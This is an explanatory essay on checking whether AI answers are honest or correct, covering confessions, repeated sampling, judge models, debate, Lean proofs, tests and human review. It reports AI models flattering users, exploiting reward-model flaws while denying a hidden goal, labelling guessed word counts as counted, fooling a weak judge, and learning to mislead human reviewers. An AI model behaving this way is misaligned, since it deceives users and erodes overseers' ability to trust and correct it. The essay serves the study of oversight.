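Developers train a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. Incentive exposure, which for a person might mean disclosing a commission, therefore means disclosing what the model's training rewarded. A model can keep a habit long after the scoring has stopped, whereas a person's interests may change when a contract ends. In this respect the reward is more like an interest that has shaped someone's honest beliefs than a bribe they hope to collect.

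If people rate a model's replies and prefer those that agree with them, training on the ratings will reward agreement. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened what had been limiting sycophancy. Someone who knew about the new reward could have predicted that the model's errors would lean toward agreeing with users, without knowing what the model believed.

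In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported the same problem in eleven leading models, which endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in their experiments also rated the sycophantic replies as better, so a developer who relied on such ratings would probably reward sycophancy.

The hidden-goal model in Anthropic's comparison is a more controlled example. Its developers first trained it on documents describing 52 invented flaws in the systems that score models' replies, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, as anyone who had seen the list could have predicted, and tests outside its training showed a general tendency to seek high scores. But it had also learned to deny this goal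 and to invent other reasons for the chocolate. A user who wants to know a model's incentives should therefore ask how it was trained rather than rely on the model's own account.

We cannot tell from the reward whether a particular false answer was a lie. A sycophantic model may say something it does not believe, or the user's opinion may have changed what it believes, as the system prompt seems to have done with Gemini. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can measure sycophancy from behaviour alone. They can ask the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions and see how much the answer changes.

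A user can make a similar correction for a sycophantic model. Suppose a model endorses 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones when nobody has expressed an opinion, but 95 and 40 per cent when the user says she believes the claim. The likelihood ratio of its agreement then falls from 9 to about 2.4. Its disagreement becomes stronger evidence that the claim is false, because it now rejects 60 per cent of false claims and only 5 per cent of true ones, which raises that ratio from 9 to 12.

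## Checking AI outputs that may be honest mistakes

A user who knows that a model is sycophantic can discount its agreement, but she still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a historian asks a model when a bridge in her town opened, and it answers 1913. The bridge opened in 1931, but the model learned the wrong date from a website that swapped the last two digits and from other sites that copied it. Telling the model to be honest would not change its answer. The historian needs a check that can catch errors even when the model is answering honestly.

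### Asking the model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training a model to report its own failures. After answering a user, the model receives a second message requesting a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the score for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

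In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted, but the first sentence has 11 words. The labels were guesses stated as fact. The model had enough information to recognize this, because it had written in its working that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. When asked to confess, it reported that it had not kept to the required lengths.

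OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those in which it followed its instructions. If it broke an instruction in 200 of 1,000 cases, the 44 it did not confess would be 22 per cent of its failures.

According to OpenAI, almost all of these misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. On the same assumed figures, if the model never confessed falsely, a user who set aside every answer with a confession would cut the share of failures from 20 per cent to about 5. But nearly all the remaining failures would be honest mistakes, which a bigger reward for confessing would not expose.

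OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge, which the model learned to fool about its answers. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it was admitting almost all its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account is easier to produce than an invented one that will convince a judge. This is plausible for deliberate cheating, but it gives no reason to expect a model to report an error it hasn't detected. If the historian asked for a confession, she would probably learn only that the model had supplied a date, as she had asked. The training was on a small scale, and OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept.

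### Asking the same question again

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues looked for errors without asking the model to judge itself. They put the same question to a model several times and used a language model to group the answers by meaning, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" counted as the same answer. They then measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. In the simplest version, if p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is the sum over all groups of

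−p log p.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, even if they are worded differently. If four answers say 1931, three say 1928, two say 1935 and one says 1940, the entropy is about 1.28. If answers weren't grouped by meaning, ten wordings of one date would look as uncertain as ten different dates.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, it rated the wrong one as more uncertain 79 per cent of the time on average. The same calculation without grouping did so 69 per cent of the time.

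Farquhar and colleagues' method, which measures the entropy of a model's repeated answers, would probably have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. It doesn't rely on the model to detect its own errors or report its doubts honestly. But Farquhar and colleagues stated that it does not cover errors a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. If a model has learned 1913 from a misprint, it will answer 1913 ten times, and the entropy will be 0, as it would be for a correct answer. The entropy would also be 0 for a model that told the same lie every time.

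Asking a question ten times takes about ten times as much computation as asking it once. Later in 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues reduced this by training simple classifiers to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity while it gives a single answer. Because the classifiers estimate the same quantity, they also miss wrong answers that a model gives consistently. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Adi Simhi and colleagues found that after small changes to a prompt, models gave wrong answers with high certainty even to some questions they could otherwise answer correctly. A user may therefore learn more by rewording a question than by repeating it.

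### Asking another model

The historian could ask a different company's model about the bridge, but this helps only if the second model did not learn the date from the same websites. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time.

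Matching errors were more common between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. They were also more common between accurate models, so models' remaining errors seem to become more alike as the models improve. Some of the matching may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are plausible, such as Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. But a user who relies on the agreement will be misled whether the models learned the error from the same page or chose the same plausible answer.

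Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model, which would also get 100 of the 1,000 wrong, judges the answers, accepting any that match its own. If the two models' errors are independent, the judge will be wrong on only 10 of the 100 questions the first model got wrong. If each question has three equally tempting wrong options, the judge will choose the same one as the first model on about 3 of those 10, and accept those answers. If the judge is instead wrong on half of the 100, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60 per cent of that half, it will accept 30 wrong answers.

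In this example, shared errors also make the judge biased. It accepts 880 answers (850 right and 30 wrong) from the model that resembles it, but only about 813 from a model whose errors are independent of its own. The first model therefore scores 88 per cent and the second 81, although both are right 90 per cent of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A developer who used such a judge to choose between models could choose the one whose mistakes the judge was least able to detect.

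A judge can also examine the reasoning instead of comparing final answers. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with human ones and reported 29 errors over three runs. Two of the researchers checked each report and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the AI had proved exactly what the statement asked for, but the human proof also covered cubes, and the judge wrongly treated their absence as a gap. A user could reasonably take this judge's warnings seriously. But these figures do not show how many errors the judge missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a proof it has passed.

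### Making two models argue

A judge working alone may not find the weak point in an argument. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human, who rewards the more convincing system. They assumed it is harder to tell a lie than to refute one. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent only has to find one part that the human can see is false.

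The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" tested whether a debate between two AI systems, one honest and one not, could help a weak judge recognise handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of each picture. It recognised about 59 per cent of the digits from random pixels and about 89 per cent when the debaters took turns choosing the pixels. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help.

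In both experiments the debaters could see evidence that the judge lacked, and one of them argued for the right answer. If both debaters have learned that the bridge opened in 1913, neither has a reason to suggest 1931. The organiser can assign one of them to argue against 1913 whatever it believes. If that debater can search the town's records, the reward for winning gives it a reason to look for a mistake it doesn't think exists. But if it can use only what it learned in training, it will have no good argument, and the human judge will sensibly side with 1913.

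In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another obstacle they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater presents a long argument with a flaw in one step, and neither side can find the flawed step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses Barnes's example of deciding whether a large number is prime.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show the number is not prime without finding these factors, but nobody knows how to find them quickly on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because none of the possible smaller factors divides it. He splits this into two claims, that no number in the lower half of the range divides it and that none in the upper half does.

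The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which, and the dishonest debater then splits the chosen half in two again. After about 1,000 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can test. The honest debater wins only if she has guessed correctly in every round, and the probability of that is about 1 in 2^1000. Otherwise, the judge finds that the number is not a factor and decides for the wrong side.

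In a debate, a dishonest debater can make a flawed argument that the opponent can't refute, even if the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. A sincere debater could therefore make such an argument by accident, by offering a thousand plausible steps of which one is wrong. The opponent might have good reason to doubt the conclusion and still be unable to say what is wrong with the argument.

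In the 2025 proposal, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then picks a step whose probability it rates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If one step in 100 is false and neither model can tell which, the estimator can give every step 99 per cent, and the prover has no reliable way to pick a step for which this estimate is badly wrong. The estimator's probabilities can therefore reflect doubt about the argument even when it can't find the flaw.

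This protection can also count against an honest prover. Suppose a sound proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the estimator gives each a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the steps are treated as independent, the whole proof has only a 37 per cent chance of being right, and the prover could not show that any single estimate was far off. The proposal's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions do not depend on such small changes in probability. An engineer who supports a claim with several separate lines of evidence might meet this condition, but one who relies on a single long derivation might not.

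When the condition holds, an honest debater can win using about as much computing power as the opponent. This is a theorem about idealised players and does not establish how trained models would behave. The estimator also needs some sign that the conclusion is false, such as the result of the quick test for primes. If the estimator shares the prover's mistaken belief about a step, it will give that step a high probability, and the error will go undetected.

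### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof without relying on anyone's beliefs. People or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof as code in the programming language Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but a checker can easily search for it. If the proof passes and has no gaps or extra axioms, the formal statement follows from the accepted axioms.

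The formal statement may still be the wrong one. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "every even prime greater than 2". No such primes exist, so the statement is true only because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a one-line proof, but that proof would have no bearing on the original question.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI tested how far such checking can support a large body of AI work by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*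 (2026).

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of the same sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

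These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody had checked most of the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae reports that he is worried about those without Lean proofs and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

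Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unchecked proofs. Suppose the model correctly solves 350 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for one in 100 of the rest. If OpenAI had posed 400 problems, readers would expect almost no false proofs. If it had posed 4,000, they would expect about 37, and nearly one claimed solution in ten would be wrong. A Lean proof of the right statement removes this worry, because its validity doesn't depend on the number of failed attempts.

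### Whether the code states the theorem

Some of the published Lean code proved less than the manuscripts claimed, and a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" would not have known. In November the Xena Project, a blog about checking mathematics by computer, reported that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code and that for about 38 of them the code did not even state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the manuscript. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who quoted the post, believes that the code for another manuscript has the same fault.

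Even specialists who try to translate a theorem faithfully make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from the journal. They reviewed each one closely by hand, looking for missing assumptions, neglected special cases and misreadings of the paper. They then asked AI models from two companies to look for mistakes. The models found faults in 11 of the 50 statements, and the team confirmed and corrected these faults before publishing the statements.

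The models also found seven papers in which the published theorem itself lacked a necessary assumption. One omitted the assumption that a quantity is at least 2. If the quantity equals 1, its logarithm is 0 and the theorem's inequality fails. The authors probably took the assumption for granted, as experts in the field would, but Lean uses only assumptions that are stated explicitly. Browning and colleagues call almost all of these slips trivial, and nobody had found another mistake in their own statements by early October. Their experience still suggests that one careful human review is not enough to establish that a formal statement means what it should.

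Another collection, FormalConjectures, had accepted 511 corrections to faulty translations by 2 October 2026, when it contained 3,604 statements. One statement can need several corrections, so the share of faulty statements cannot be calculated from these figures.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof beside it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, together with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They point out that an AI system asked to turn a written proof into Lean succeeds if it finds any proof that Lean will accept. If the written argument is flawed, the system may use a sound argument in the Lean proof instead, and readers of the written version will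 not know that the argument was replaced.

The theorem is probably true despite this mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, someone who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can rely on the code. But a mathematician who wants to use an idea from the written proof has to check that proof separately.

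Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They rank this task as harder than deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Their result concerns a method that would work for all texts, so it does not prevent people from settling what one theorem means. When Browning's team were unsure what an author meant, they asked the author.

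Many theorems are still hard to state in Lean. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to write in Lean, and 74 fell into the two hardest categories. The team translated none of these 74, because Lean's mathematical library lacks many of the definitions they would need. Claims outside mathematics usually depend on facts about the world. The historian can't prove from axioms when her bridge opened, so she needs the town's records.

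### Tests with the wrong answers

Programmers check code by running it on cases where they know what should happen. Such tests can expose an honest mistake as readily as a deliberate one, but the people who write them make mistakes too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that human developers screened for quality. A model passes a task if its repair passes a set of tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the task never mentioned. Because of how OpenAI chose the tasks, this rate does not apply to the full set of 500, but the faulty tasks it found, about 82, make up at least 16 per cent of that set.

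In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The new version addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong for 10 of them. A model that always gives the right answer scores 90, while one that has memorised the key scores 100. Training a model to match the key rewards the 10 wrong answers and may turn them into consistent errors. A developer could find some of the key's mistakes by looking at questions that several strong models get "wrong". But an audit that looks only at failures will miss tests so weak that they pass incorrect work.

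Computer calculations in published proofs can have similar faults. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) examined a proof in a mathematical physics journal that relied on the authors' own programs and found 11 defects that affected the proof. The published calculation does not establish the theorem, though Zheng does not claim that the theorem is false. Lean's kernel is safer because many people use the same small program for many different proofs, so a fault in it would have many chances to be noticed.

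### Human reviewers

People still have to decide whether a theorem in Lean has the right meaning or a test measures the right thing. They also review the many AI answers that no program can check. Fluent writing makes this harder, because a wrong answer may lack the hesitations or clumsy phrases that might make a reader suspicious.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether common training methods make models' mistakes harder to catch. They trained models using rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made their answers more convincing. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming. Nobody had instructed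 the models to deceive. The models are older and the reviewers had little time, so the size of the effect may differ when an expert carefully checks a current model's answers.

Experts with more time also miss errors. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, 10 research problems set by mathematicians. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. After receiving comments from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the proofs were likely to be correct, but it had changed its mind about one it had previously been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

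A reviewer can also report an error that isn't there. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. One reviewer had reported an apparent error in a formula about the probability of failure. The program that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, so the symbol for failure became the symbol for success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the reviewer withdrew it after someone checked the original page.

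None of the 18 assessments contains a report of an error in a main result that was confirmed under further scrutiny. But Sienicki and Sienicki say this does not mean the proofs have been verified, because some reviewers checked particular calculations and others looked mainly at the structure of the argument. Two reviewers of the same chapter found no error, yet one wanted only minor changes while the other thought parts of the argument were too compressed to check. A review is more useful if it lists the steps the reviewer did not check, since an honest mistake could be in any of them.

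Later research can provide a check that doesn't require reading the original proof. One of OpenAI's ten results concerned how hard it is to find even an approximate solution to a problem about grids of points. A mathematician named Song has since claimed a stronger result. If the two papers define the problem the same way, the stronger result implies OpenAI's, so a flaw in OpenAI's proof would no longer make the conclusion doubtful.

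Such follow-up takes time that reviewers may not have when hundreds of manuscripts arrive at once. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. The quality of the writing may lead experts to ignore a correct proof or accept a false one.

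The table compares how well each check works against lies, errors that vary between attempts, and consistent errors that the model does not detect.

| Check | Lie | Varying error | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | Yes, if training has made the model candid | Partly, if the model notices its own doubt | No |
| Repeated sampling | Only if the story changes | Yes | No |
| Second model as judge | Yes, if the judge knows better | Yes, if the judge knows better | Only if the judge does not share the error |
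| Debate | Yes, if the opponent can find the flaw | Yes, if the opponent can find the flaw | Only if a debater has or can find contrary evidence |
| Software tests | Yes, if they are correct and cover the fault | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, if the formal statement has the intended meaning | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
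| Human review | Partly | Partly | Partly, if the reviewer has independent evidence |
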